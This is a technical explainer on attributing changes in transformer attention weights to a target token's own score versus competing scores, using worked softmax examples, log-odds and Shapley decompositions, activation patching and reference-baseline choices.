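# Separating the effect of a target's own score from the effect of competing scores in softmax attention

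## Why can attention to a token change when its own score does not?

Attention moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words) in a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer does this in many small units called attention heads. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much of the early work in this area, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. For each position in a text, a head assigns a weight to every token up to that point, and those weights sum to one.

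Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, rely heavily on attention weights. Suppose a head puts most of its weight on the name "Mary", and after some change to the input it no longer does. The change may have weakened the match between the head and "Mary". But because the weights must sum to one, the weight on "Mary" also falls if the change left that match alone and made some other token a better match.

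### Inside one attention head

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token), and each attention head and feed-forward block adds its output to it. Because the updates are sums, a researcher can split the vector at any depth into the contributions of the components before it. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step around each block, complicates this, and many interpretability studies leave it out. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's methods, omits it from its equations.

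A head uses three learned matrices to turn the residual stream at each position into three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The receiving position takes in information from source positions. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) informally describes the query as representing the information the receiving position needs, the key as what the head compares with the query, and the value as the content that goes into the output. The computation for one receiving position with query q has three steps.

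1. For each source position j, the head takes the dot product of q with the key k_j and divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in each vector: s_j = q·k_j/√d. This is the attention score.
2. Softmax turns the row of scores into attention weights: p_j = exp(s_j)/Z. The normaliser Z is the sum of exp(s) over all scores in the row, the score of j included.
3. The head adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight: p_1·v_1 + p_2·v_2 + … . A fourth learned matrix maps the result back into the residual stream at the receiving position.

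Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced this scheme with the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They divide by √d because the dot product of two vectors with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1 has variance d, and they suspected that very large scores would leave softmax with gradients too small to learn from. They also use a mask that sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which gives those tokens a weight of zero, so that a model learning to predict the next token cannot draw on them.

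The scores form a square table with a row for each receiving position and a column for each source position. Softmax works on each row separately. Papers use the term "attention score" differently. Zhang and colleagues apply it to the table after softmax, while many others apply it to s_j, also called the attention logit.

Elhage and colleagues describe a head as doing two separable jobs. Queries and keys determine which tokens it draws on, and values determine what it moves from them. They imagine running an attention-only model, recording every attention weight, and then running it again with those weights frozen. The output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, which makes it much easier to analyse. Freezing the weights does not explain how they arose. Elhage and colleagues describe each weight as a function of the source token and the receiving token, but note in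 a footnote that it strictly depends on every source token in the row, through softmax. A token's weight can therefore change even when its own score does not.

### A row of three tokens

Suppose a row has three source tokens. The target, the token whose weight needs explaining, has a score of 2. Its competitors are a rival with a score of 1 and the first token of the text with a score of 0. (A real row would also contain the receiving position itself, but leaving it out keeps the arithmetic short.) The exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, so their sum Z is 11.107 and the weights are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

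*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that when no position matches well, the attention weights must still sum to one, so the weight collects on a token with little content. This is typically the first token, the only one visible from every position. In real heads, its share can be much larger than 0.090.

If the rival's score rises from 1 to 3 and the other two scores stay the same, the target's exponential is still 7.389, but Z grows to 28.475 and the target's weight drops to 0.259. The target loses about three fifths of its weight although its own score has not changed. Lowering the target's score from 2 to 0.26, with the rival still at 1, would have produced the same weight.

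| Row | Scores (target, rival, first) | Z | Weights (target, rival, first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 1, 0 | 11.107 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Rival raised | 2, 3, 0 | 28.475 | 0.259, 0.705, 0.035 |
| Target lowered | 0.26, 1, 0 | 5.015 | 0.259, 0.542, 0.199 |

The target's weight is the same in the last two rows, but the other weights differ. Raising the rival's score lowers the weights of the target and the first token, and the rival gains all the weight they lose. Lowering the target's score increases both competitors' weights by the same factor, about 2.2. The head's output therefore differs between the two cases, even though the target contributes equally to both.

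Each row of the table can be computed from the previous one without going back to the scores. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that each new weight is proportional to the old weight times exp(change in score). For the raised rival this gives 0.245 × exp(2), or about 1.81, while the other two values stay at 0.665 and 0.090. Dividing each by their sum gives the second row. A competitor's rise therefore counts in proportion to the weight it already had. If the first token's score had gone up by 2 instead of the rival's, the target would have fallen only to 0.42, because the first token's weight was just 0.090.

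### Which scores a changed query or key can reach

In a real model, attention scores change because an earlier component changed a query or a key. A changed query can alter that query's scores for every token, whereas a changed key can alter only the scores for its own token.

All the scores in a row share one query. If the query changes by Δq, the score of each source token j changes by Δq·k_j/√d, so a score stays the same only if Δq is perpendicular to that token's key. If every score shifts by the same constant, all the exponentials grow by the same factor and no weight changes. But a target's weight can fall even when its score rises. Suppose a new query changes the toy row from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 4, 0). The target's score rises from 2 to 3, but its weight falls from 0.665 to 0.265 because a competing score rises by more.

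Each source position has one key. Changing that key changes only one score in a row, but all the weights in the row shift because Z changes. Every receiving position that can attend to the token uses the same key, so one score changes in each of those rows. This is also true of rotary position embeddings, which Zhang and colleagues note most modern models use. They put word-order information directly into the queries and keys, but each source token still has one key.

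A change to the residual stream at one position can alter that position's query, key and value at once, because the head computes all three from the same vector. Elhage and colleagues distinguish Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition by which of a later head's three vectors an earlier head alters. Q- and K-composition change the later head's attention weights, while V-composition changes only the information it moves.

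Zou and colleagues added a concept vector (a direction in the residual stream that stands for some concept) at one of ten candidate tokens and asked Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B which token they had altered. For the heads that influence whether the model reports a change at all, they wrote the change in each score as a key part, Δk_j·q_new/√d, plus a query part, k_j,old·Δq/√d. The sum is exact because the key part includes the product of the two changes. In all three models, removing the key part hurt accuracy more than removing the query part. This split separates the effects of key and query changes, but it reveals little about whether the target's score or its competitors' scores moved, because a changed key may belong to the target or a competitor, and a changed query generally moves both.

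### Activation patching

The standard tool for making a controlled change inside a model is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation in one run with its value from another run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris", and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the output. In a third run, again on the corrupted prompt, the researcher replaces one component's activation with the stored clean value and lets the model recompute everything after it. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries something that matters for the difference between the prompts. Repeating this for every head shows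 which ones are important.

Most researchers measure the movement by either the probability of the right answer or the logit difference, which is the model's raw output score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, scaled so that the corrupted run is 0 and the clean run is 1. They also recommend making the corrupted prompt by swapping in a similar word rather than adding random noise to the embeddings. Noise probably pushes the model into states that ordinary text does not produce, and in their tests the two methods identified different heads as important.

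The patch can go in either direction. The procedure above, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call denoising in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean one was necessary. The two methods can identify different components. Suppose a component C works only if A and B both do. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both, but denoising only one of them doesn't restore the behaviour because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the behaviour, while noising only one has no effect because the other still works.

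Zou and colleagues patched in both directions, choosing a separate set of 32 heads for each direction. Patching the heads' outputs from an altered run into a clean run made the models report a change more often, and patching clean outputs into an altered run made them answer "none" more often.

A researcher can patch the residual stream or a head's query, key, row of attention weights, or output. The choice matters for questions about attention because patching the residual stream or a query usually changes both the target's score and the competitors' scores.

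### Two explanations for one drop

Attention to a target can fall because the head stopped recognising it or because a competing token's score rose, and a researcher would investigate these two causes differently. In the toy row with the rival's score raised, the target's key is undamaged, so a search for damage there would find nothing. Resetting the target's score to its starting value would also change nothing, because it is still 2, but resetting the rival's score would restore the target's full weight of 0.665. In the row with the target's score lowered, resetting the target's score would restore that weight and resetting the rival's would change nothing.

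A well-known circuit in GPT-2 small shows how hard it can be to separate these two effects. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Late in the network, heads they called Name Movers put an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name and copy it to the output. Four earlier heads feed the Name Movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues replaced that input with its value from prompts with unrelated names, the weight on the first "John" went up and the weight on "Mary" went down. They called the four heads S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject, John) because they concluded that the heads normally reduce attention to John. That is probably right, but the heads act through the query, which affects Mary's score as well as John's, and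 the weights would shift in much the same way if part of the change came from Mary's score.

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied how persuasive text in the prompt affects heads that copy one of several answer options. They patched the attention weights from a clean run into the persuaded run and left the values unchanged. The result supports their view that persuasion works mainly by changing which option the heads attend to. But the patch restores the whole row of weights at once, so it too cannot show whether the original option's score fell or another option's score rose.

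Attention to a token can also fall because of many competing tokens, with no single one identifiable as the cause. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) reports tests on BABILong, a benchmark that hides a relevant fact in long background text. The supporting fact stayed the same while the background grew from zero to about 4,000 tokens. An individual background token became less likely to outrank the supporting tokens in every model, but there were so many more background tokens that more of them ranked above the support overall.

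## How can a change in attention be split exactly into two parts?

Most interventions change the target's score and its competitors' scores together. Suppose an intervention changes the toy row's scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 3, 3 and 0. The target's score rises by 1, but its weight falls from 0.665 to 0.488 because a competitor's score rises by 2. A useful split would assign a positive number to the target's rise and a negative number to the competitor's, and the two would add up to the actual change in weight.

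Whether the split is unique depends on how one measures the attention weight p. In log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), the two parts are the same whichever change comes first. In probability, several different splits add up exactly, and the choice among them is a convention. One can also use log p, which is the most often misleading of the three measures.

Below, s_u is the score of token u in the base run, Δs_u is the change in that score, and a prime marks a quantity from the intervened run.

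### The change in the logarithm of a weight

Each new weight is proportional to the old weight times exp(change in score), which is why the toy table's rows followed from one another. In an appendix to their study of introspection, Zou and colleagues derive this relation and turn it into a formula for the logarithm of a weight in three steps.

1. Write each new score as the old score plus its change. The target's new weight is then p'_t = exp(s_t + Δs_t) / Σ_u exp(s_u + Δs_u), where the sum runs over every token in the row.
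2. Split each exponential into exp(s_u) · exp(Δs_u), and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the old normaliser Z. Since exp(s_u)/Z is the old weight p_u, this gives p'_t = p_t exp(Δs_t) / Σ_u p_u exp(Δs_u).
3. Divide by p_t and take logarithms: log(p'_t/p_t) = Δs_t − log Σ_u p_u exp(Δs_u).

The sum in the last line equals Z'/Z, so the last term is the change in log Z. In the example the sum is 0.665 × e + 0.245 × e² + 0.090 = 3.707, and its logarithm is 1.310. The logarithm of the target's weight therefore changes by 1 − 1.310 = −0.310. This matches the weights, since exp(−0.310) and 0.488/0.665 are both about 0.733.

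The derivation contains no approximation, so the identity holds for changes of any size. However, the mask must exclude the same positions in both runs, as Zou and colleagues point out. Adding a token to the prompt breaks the identity, because the new token has no old weight to multiply. The identity still holds when an intervention removes a token, because a score change of minus infinity multiplies the old weight by zero.

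### The target's score counts twice

The first term of the identity is the target's own change, but the second term also contains part of that change because Z includes the target's exponential. The identity therefore doesn't fully separate the target's change from everything else.

If the target's score rises from 2 to 3 and the competing scores stay fixed, Z grows from 11.107 to 23.804. This raises log Z by 0.76, so log p_t rises by only 0.24. Treating the second term as a measure of competition would give a competitive effect of −0.76, even though no competing score changed.

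When the target's score alone rises by δ, log Z rises by log(1 + p_t(exp(δ) − 1)), so the size of the double count depends on how much weight the target already has. For a rise of 1:

| Target's weight before | Rise in log Z | Rise in log p_t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.090 | 0.144 | 0.856 |
| 0.665 | 0.762 | 0.238 |
| 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.006 |

A target with very little weight hardly affects Z, so the identity nearly separates the effect of its own score from the effect of competing scores. For a target with nearly all the weight in its row, almost all of the change in its own score also appears in log Z. This is a problem because researchers often want to explain heads that put most of their weight on one token.

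The target's share of the change in log Z depends on whether its score or the rival's changes first. In the main example, log Z rises by 1.310. If the target's score changes first, the target accounts for 0.762 of the rise and the rival for 0.548. If the rival's score changes first, the target accounts for 0.369 and the rival for 0.941. Because the order is arbitrary, using a quantity in which the target's score appears only once is a better solution than trying to repair the identity by subtracting the target's share.

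The log-ratio identity is still useful for comparing tokens within a row, because the change in log Z is the same for every token and cancels when one token's log ratio is subtracted from another's. Zou and colleagues use the identity to compare many injected concepts on the same prompt. The base weights are the same for every concept, so they conclude that a head's attention can differ between concepts only because the score changes differ.

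### The log-odds form

The weight on everything except the target is 1 − p_t, which equals the sum of the competitors' exponentials divided by Z. The odds of the target are p_t/(1 − p_t). Both the numerator and the denominator contain a division by Z, so Z cancels:

p_t/(1 − p_t) = exp(s_t) / Σ_{u≠t} exp(s_u).

Taking logarithms gives log-odds = s_t − C, where C is the competitor term, the logarithm of the sum of the competitors' exponentials. The change between two runs is then

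Δlog-odds = Δs_t − ΔC.

The target's score appears once, and C does not contain it. In the example, C rises by 1.735, from log(e + 1) = 1.313 to log(e³ + 1) = 3.049. The target's score rises by 1, so the log-odds change by 1 − 1.735 = −0.735. The weights give the same change, up to rounding, as the log-odds fall from 0.687 at a weight of 0.665 to −0.049 at a weight of 0.488.

The form also gives sensible results when only one score changes. If the target's score rises by 1, the split is +1 for the target and exactly 0 for the competitors, whatever weight the target started with. If the rival's score rises from 1 to 3, the split is 0 for the target and −1.735 for the competitors.

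C behaves like the score of a single combined competitor. In the base row, one competitor with a score of 1.313 would leave the target with the same weight as the rival and the first token together do. C is at least as large as the highest competing score, and many weak competitors can push it well above that. For example, n competitors with the same score s give C = s + log n. The base weights and the score changes are enough to compute ΔC, which equals log Σ_{u≠t} q_u exp(Δs_u), where q_u = p_u/(1 − p_t) is competitor u's share of the weight that the target does not have. In the base row, the rival's share is 0.731 and the first token's is 0.269, so ΔC = log(0.731 × e² + 0.269) = log 5.671 = 1.735.

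If one intervention changes the scores and a second changes them again, the two values of Δs_t also add up to the total change in the target's score, and the two values of ΔC add up to the total change in C.

The same cancellation takes a simpler form for two individual tokens, where the log ratio of their weights in a row equals the difference between their scores. *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives* (Huang, Chlon and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to solve for edits directly. Because each score is linear in the query, so is each log ratio. If the requested ratios are compatible, a single linear solve can find, for example, the smallest change to the input of a head's query that makes the weight ratio of one pair of tokens 4 to 1 while leaving another pair's ratio unchanged. In the toy example, the log ratio of target to rival falls from 1 to 0, while the log ratio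 of target to first token rises from 2 to 3. The target's log-odds combine these two comparisons.

One drawback of the combined comparison is that C is the logarithm of a sum, so the competitors' separate effects on C generally don't add up to its total change. Suppose the target stays at 2 while the rival goes from 1 to 3 and the first token from 0 to 2. Both competitors have risen by 2, so C rises by exactly 2. But the rival's rise alone would have raised C by 1.735, and the first token's rise alone would have raised it by 1, for a total of 2.735. The log-odds form separates the target from its competitors as a group, but dividing ΔC among the individual competitors again requires a convention.

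### Four cells for the change in probability

A drawback of log-odds is that a head multiplies its values by the attention weights, not by their log-odds. The same fall of 0.735 in log-odds takes a weight of 0.665 down to 0.488 but a weight of 0.99 only to about 0.979, so it changes the head's output less in the second case. Someone who wants to know how much attention the target lost, and why, may prefer an answer in units of weight.

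One way to split the change exactly is to compute the target's attention weight for every combination of old and new scores. Two of these combinations are mixed rows, which take the target's score from one run and the competitors' scores from the other.

| Target's score | Competitors' scores | Row | Target's weight | Target's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.687 |
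| New | Old | 3, 1, 0 | 0.844 | 1.687 |
| Old | New | 2, 3, 0 | 0.259 | −1.049 |
| New | New | 3, 3, 0 | 0.488 | −0.049 |

If the target's score changes first, the weight rises from 0.665 to 0.844, a gain of 0.179. The change in the competitors' scores then lowers it to 0.488, a loss of 0.356. If the competitors' scores change first, the weight falls from 0.665 to 0.259, a loss of 0.406, and the change in the target's score then raises it by 0.228. Both orders give the actual total change of −0.177, up to rounding, but the size of each part differs by about 0.05 between them.

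In the log-odds column, the order makes no difference. The target's rise adds 1 and the competitors' change subtracts 1.735 either way. Order affects the weight because the weight is an S-shaped function of the log-odds, steepest where the weight is one half. The target's rise therefore adds more when it takes the weight from 0.259 to 0.488, near the steep middle, than when it takes it from 0.665 to 0.844, where the curve flattens.

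The difference of 0.050 is called the interaction, and it equals the weight in the last row, minus the two mixed weights, plus the weight in the first row. It belongs to neither change alone. A common way to divide it is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which gives each participant its average contribution over all the orders in which the participants could join. With two participants, there are only two orders. The target's share is the average of 0.179 and 0.228, about +0.203, and the competitors' share is the average of −0.356 and −0.406, about −0.381. Up to rounding, these add to −0.177. Each share also equals that side's effect when it changes alone plus half of the interaction.

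The Shapley split treats the two sides alike, and it rests on four weights that a researcher can check by running the model with each combination of scores. Softmax uses all the scores in a row at once, so there is little reason to prefer changing one side first. But dividing the interaction equally is an accounting convention that doesn't correspond to anything inside the model. If the interaction is large compared with the two parts, the four weights are more informative than the averages. The result can also depend on how the competitors are grouped. Here they all count as one participant, and the target's share could be different if several of them changed and each counted separately.

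The same choice comes up wherever two changed quantities multiply, and researchers make it differently. If an intervention changes both a head's weights and its values, part of the change in output comes from the two changes together. Zou and colleagues count that part with the change in values. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide it equally in *DeltaTrace*, a method for tracing a model's response back to the words in its prompt, because this treats both orders of change (weights first or values first) equally. Huang and colleagues keep it as a separate term, and all three decompositions are exact.

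The shared part can be large. Huang and colleagues replaced the keys and values of spans of text with ones from another prompt in two sizes of Qwen2.5, and predicted how far the model's preference for the right answer would move. Leaving out the shared term and adding only the separate estimates for the keys and the values made the average error more than nine times larger in all six settings they tried.

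They also measured an interaction caused by softmax. Rotary position embeddings spread position information over several frequency bands. Editing two bands of a key changes its score by exactly the sum of the two separate changes, so if the head's output does not change by the sum of its separate changes, the difference must come from softmax. With keys shifted by 16 positions, the interaction between the fast and middle bands was 3% to 9% of the size of the combined change, and with a shift of 128 positions it was 16% to 27%. The order of changes may therefore hardly matter for small interventions, but for larger ones it can shift a good part of the effect from one part of the split to the other.

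### Updating a row when one score changes

Getting from old weights to new ones is simplest when only one score changes. Xiang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop the Flip-Flop*, give a rule for that case. If the score of token i changes by δ, then

- the weight of token i becomes p_i exp(δ)/r, and
- the weight of every other token becomes p_j/r, where r = 1 + p_i(exp(δ) − 1).

The proof takes one line. The new normaliser is the old one minus exp(s_i) plus exp(s_i + δ), which equals Z times r.

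Xiang and colleagues needed the rule for a kind of language model that fills in many blanked-out words at once and later rechecks some of them. To recheck a word fairly, the model has to predict it without looking at it, while every other position still sees it as before. Their method runs attention once using the word's stored key, then corrects only the score that the word's position gives itself. They note that this correction rescales the entire row. The rule accounts for the rescaling, so they don't need a second attention pass.

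In the toy example, raising the target's score by 1 gives r = 1 + 0.665 × 1.718 = 2.143, so the target's weight becomes 0.665 × e/2.143 = 0.844, as in the first mixed row. Raising the rival's score by 2 instead gives r = 2.564 and a weight of 0.259, as in the second. Applying both updates in sequence gives 0.488 in either order, although the intermediate weight depends on the order.

The log-odds form works because, under this rule, changing the target's score by δ multiplies every competitor's attention weight by the same factor r and the target's odds by exactly exp(δ).

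Blocking a token is the extreme case, where δ is minus infinity and r is 1 − p_i. Removing the rival from the base row would raise the target's weight to 0.665/0.755, or 0.881. Huang and colleagues extend this to deleting a group of tokens, which divides each remaining weight by one minus the group's total weight.

### Small changes and the softmax derivative

For a very small change in scores, all the splits of the probability agree. The derivative of log Z with respect to any score s_j is the weight p_j, and log p_t is s_t − log Z. It follows that

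∂p_t/∂s_j = p_t(1{j=t} − p_j),

where 1{j=t} is 1 if j is the target and 0 otherwise. The target's own score has a slope of p_t(1 − p_t), and each competitor's score has a slope of −p_t p_j. Multiplying each slope by the change in that score gives an estimate that adds up across every token in the row, which is convenient, since each competitor gets its own number.

But the slopes are correct only at the starting point. In the example, the target's part is 0.665 × 0.335 × 1 = +0.223 and the rival's part is −0.665 × 0.245 × 2 = −0.326. The total is −0.103, but the true change is −0.177. The estimate understates the competition because it uses the rival's starting weight of 0.245 throughout, while the actual weight doubles as the rival's score rises.

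Huang and colleagues give an exact expression for what such an estimate leaves out, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The change in log Z equals the average score change, weighted by the old weights, plus the KL divergence from the old weights to the new ones. In the example, the weighted average is 1.155 and the divergence is 0.155, which add up to the 1.310 found above. The divergence is tiny for small changes, and for larger ones it limits the error. A first-order estimate of the target's weight can be wrong by at most the divergence times the larger of p_t and 1 − p_t. Here the limit is 0.103 and the actual error is 0.074. Huang and colleagues have not measured how close such limits come to the actual error in real models.

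Their experiments show that linear estimates can fail badly for large edits. They ran 92,160 edits on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that rotated some keys as if their tokens were 16 or 128 positions away, and compared the predicted change in the answer with the measured one. Calculating the head's response exactly gave an average error 74% to 83% smaller than the linear estimate's, and 36% to 51% smaller than that of always predicting no effect. The linear estimate was therefore less accurate on average than predicting no effect. Not all of that failure comes from softmax, because the linear estimate also treated the rotation of the keys as a straight line, and some of the rotations were large. For the smallest rotations, the exact and linear predictions were about equally accurate.

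### An exact rule for finite changes

Liang and colleagues wanted a method as convenient as the derivative but without its error. They compare a model's response to a full prompt with its response when an end-of-text token replaces some of the words, and distribute the difference over those words by passing it backwards through the network, one operation at a time. Instead of the slope at a single point, which ordinary backpropagation uses, they use the slope of the straight line between the two runs, so each step accounts for the whole change.

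For softmax, the rule follows from the log-ratio identity.

1. For each token, define ℓ_i as the change in its weight divided by the change in the logarithm of its weight. Mathematicians call this the logarithmic mean of the old and new weights, and it always lies between them. If the weight doesn't change, ℓ_i is the weight itself.
2. By that definition, Δp_i = ℓ_i × Δlog p_i, and the log-ratio identity turns this into Δp_i = ℓ_i(Δs_i − Δlog Z).
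3. The weights sum to one in both runs, so their changes sum to zero. This forces Δlog Z to equal Σ_j ℓ_j Δs_j/τ, where τ is the sum of all the ℓ_j.
4. Substituting gives Δp_i = ℓ_i(Δs_i − Σ_j ℓ_j Δs_j/τ).

Liang and colleagues write the result for the whole row as Δp = (diag(ℓ) − ℓℓᵀ/τ)Δz, where z is the vector of scores and diag(ℓ) is the matrix with ℓ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. As the two runs approach each other, ℓ_i approaches p_i and τ approaches 1, so the matrix multiplying Δz approaches the softmax derivative.

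The rule reproduces the example exactly:

| Token | Old weight | New weight | ℓ | Δs | Δs − Δlog Z | Δp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.665 | 0.488 | 0.572 | 1 | −0.310 | −0.177 |
| Rival | 0.245 | 0.488 | 0.352 | 2 | 0.690 | +0.243 |
| First | 0.090 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0 | −1.310 | −0.066 |

The three values of ℓ add up to τ = 0.975, and (0.572 × 1 + 0.352 × 2)/0.975 gives the same Δlog Z as before, 1.310.

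Grouping the rule's terms by whether they contain the target's score change or the competitors' splits the change in attention into two parts. The target's part is ℓ_t(1 − ℓ_t/τ)Δs_t, or +0.236, and the competitors' part is −0.414. These again add up to −0.177, but they differ from the Shapley shares of +0.203 and −0.381. They also lie outside the range given by the two orders of changing the scores, since changing the target's score raises its weight by 0.179 or 0.228, depending on whether the competitors' scores have already changed. This happens because each ℓ depends on both runs, so the slope assigned to the target already reflects the competitors' final scores.

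The change in probability can therefore be split exactly in more than one way. Step 2 above fixes each token's total, but many different sets of slopes give the same totals. Integrated gradients, an older method that Liang and colleagues cite, averages the derivative along a path between the two runs. On a straight path from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 3, 0), it gives another exact split. So does multiplying both log-odds parts by Δp/Δlog-odds, which is 0.241 here.

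| Method | Target's part | Competitors' part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target changes first | +0.179 | −0.356 | −0.177 |
| Competitors change first | +0.228 | −0.406 | −0.177 |
| Shapley average | +0.203 | −0.381 | −0.177 |
| DeltaTrace's rule | +0.236 | −0.414 | −0.177 |
| Integrated gradients, straight path | +0.240 | −0.417 | −0.177 |
| Rescaled log-odds | +0.241 | −0.419 | −0.177 |
| Softmax derivative at the base run | +0.223 | −0.326 | −0.103 |

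Each part and each sum is rounded separately, so some rows seem to be off by 0.001. The direction of each effect is the same under every method, and the competitors' effect is always the larger. The exact methods give values between 0.18 and 0.24 for the target's part, so a claim that relies on a difference of that size would depend on the method.

The last two exact rows in the table are closer to DeltaTrace's rule than to the Shapley average. Merging the rival and the first token into a single competitor with score C makes DeltaTrace's rule give +0.241 and −0.419, which is exactly the rescaled log-odds split. The rule's answer therefore depends on whether the competitors are merged, even though the first token's score never changes in this example. The Shapley split doesn't have this problem here, because a competitor whose score stays the same contributes nothing, whatever order the scores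 are changed in.

Liang and colleagues tested their method, DeltaTrace, on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B. They masked the words that each method ranked as most important and measured how quickly the model's score for its original response dropped. DeltaTrace was the best of seven methods on 10 tasks by one measure and on 11 by another. These results are decent evidence for the chain of rules as a whole, but they give little reason to prefer this softmax split to the others, because the chain also includes rules for values, normalisation and feed-forward blocks.

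### Choosing a form

The forms suit different jobs, and the table below sets out what each one guarantees.

| Form | Exact for large changes? | Do the parts add up? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio identity | Yes | Yes, but log Z contains part of the target's change | Computing new weights; comparing tokens in one row |
| Log-odds form | Yes | Yes, in either order, for the target against all competitors together | Separating the target's score from competition |
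| Four cells with Shapley average | Yes | Yes, after halving the interaction | Reporting both effects in units of weight |
| Single-score update | Yes | Gives a new row and no split | Filling in mixed rows; blocking a token |
| Softmax derivative | No | Yes for each token, but to an approximate total | Small changes; fast screening |
| DeltaTrace's rule | Yes | Yes for each token, with slopes that depend on both runs | Passing a large change back through many layers |

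The log-odds form is the best default for explaining why one target gained or lost attention. It is the only one of these splits that is exact, separates the target's score from the competitors' scores, and gives the same parts in either order. The four weights should be reported with it, because they show whether the effect is large enough to matter for the head's output and how much the two changes interact. In the example, a report could give log-odds parts of +1 and −1.735 with weights of 0.665, 0.844, 0.259 and 0.488, and a reader could recompute almost any of the other splits from those figures. The log-odds parts still depend on the raw score changes, so adding the same amount to every score in the row would change both parts without changing any weight.

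## How much of the split depends on the choice of reference?

Adding the same constant to every score in a row leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The total change in a weight is therefore well defined, but how it splits between the target's own score and the competing scores depends on the reference chosen for the scores.

Adding the same constant to every score in a row is the only change in scores that leaves all the row's weights unchanged. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) proves this while working out when a head's attention stays the same after its input is transformed. The constant can differ from row to row, so *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) counts one free constant for each head and receiving position.

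### A shift that reverses the sign

In the example, the intervention changes the row from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 3, 0). Subtracting 1.5 from every score in the new row gives (1.5, 1.5, −1.5) and leaves the weights at 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. But the target's score then appears to have fallen by 0.5 instead of rising by 1. This changes both mixed rows and everything computed from them.

| Quantity | New row (3, 3, 0) | New row (1.5, 1.5, −1.5) |
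|---|---|---|
| Target's weight, before and after | 0.665, 0.488 | 0.665, 0.488 |
| Weight with only the target's score changed | 0.844 | 0.547 |
| Weight with only the competitors' scores changed | 0.259 | 0.611 |
| Log-odds parts (target, competitors) | +1, −1.735 | −0.5, −0.235 |
| Shapley shares (target, competitors) | +0.203, −0.381 | −0.121, −0.056 |

In the middle column, the target's own score raised its attention, but competing scores lowered it by more. In the right-hand column, the target's own score caused most of the loss. Both splits add up to the true change of −0.177, and the weights give no reason to prefer either.

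Other ways of splitting the change have the same problem. Liang and colleagues' rule for finite changes gives the target +0.236 with the raw scores and −0.118 after the shift. The rule multiplies each score change by a slope, and the slopes for any one weight add to zero across the row, so a uniform shift cancels out of the total but still changes each token's share. The exact methods compared earlier agreed on the direction of each effect only because they all started from the same raw scores.

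### A row of two tokens

With only two tokens, a target with a score of 2 and a competing token with a score of 1, the target's weight is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.731. If an intervention makes both weights 0.5, the difference between the scores must have fallen from 1 to 0. The target's score may have dropped to 1, the competing score may have risen to 2, or both may have risen by different amounts. Measuring the weights can't distinguish these cases.

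In the toy table at the start, raising the rival's score gave the target the same weight as lowering the target's own score, but gave the first token a different weight. That difference identifies the cause only if the first token's score stayed the same, because lowering the target's score by 1.74 produces exactly the same three weights as raising both competitors' scores by 1.74.

A row of N attention weights determines only N − 1 independent differences between scores, so the scores' overall level stays undetermined however many tokens are added. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* describes each row with N − 1 log ratios, each comparing one token's weight with that of the last token in the row. Subtracting one of these log ratios from another gives the log ratio for any other pair.

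### What each reference assumes

A researcher can remove the ambiguity by measuring every score from a reference r that moves with the row, so that adding c to every score also adds c to r. The log-odds parts are then

target's part = Δs_t − Δr, and competitors' part = −(ΔC − Δr).

Δr cancels from the sum, so every reference gives the correct total of −0.735. The table shows how the example splits under several references. Using raw scores is the same as setting Δr to zero.

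| Reference | Δr | Target's part | Competitors' part | Target's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0 | +1 | −1.735 | +0.203 |
| Mean of the row | +1 | 0 | −0.735 | 0 |
| Mean of the competitors | +1 | 0 | −0.735 | 0 |
| First token | 0 | +1 | −1.735 | +0.203 |
| The rival | +2 | −1 | +0.265 | −0.238 |
| log Z | +1.310 | −0.310 | −0.425 | −0.075 |

The attention weights alone are enough to compute every row of this table except the first, because the other references depend only on differences between scores.

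Using raw scores assumes that a score of zero means the same thing in both runs. Lee (2026) argues in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* that raw scores carry a baseline that differs between receiving positions, because a long query vector can produce high dot products with all the keys, relevant or not. An intervention that changes the query can change that baseline.

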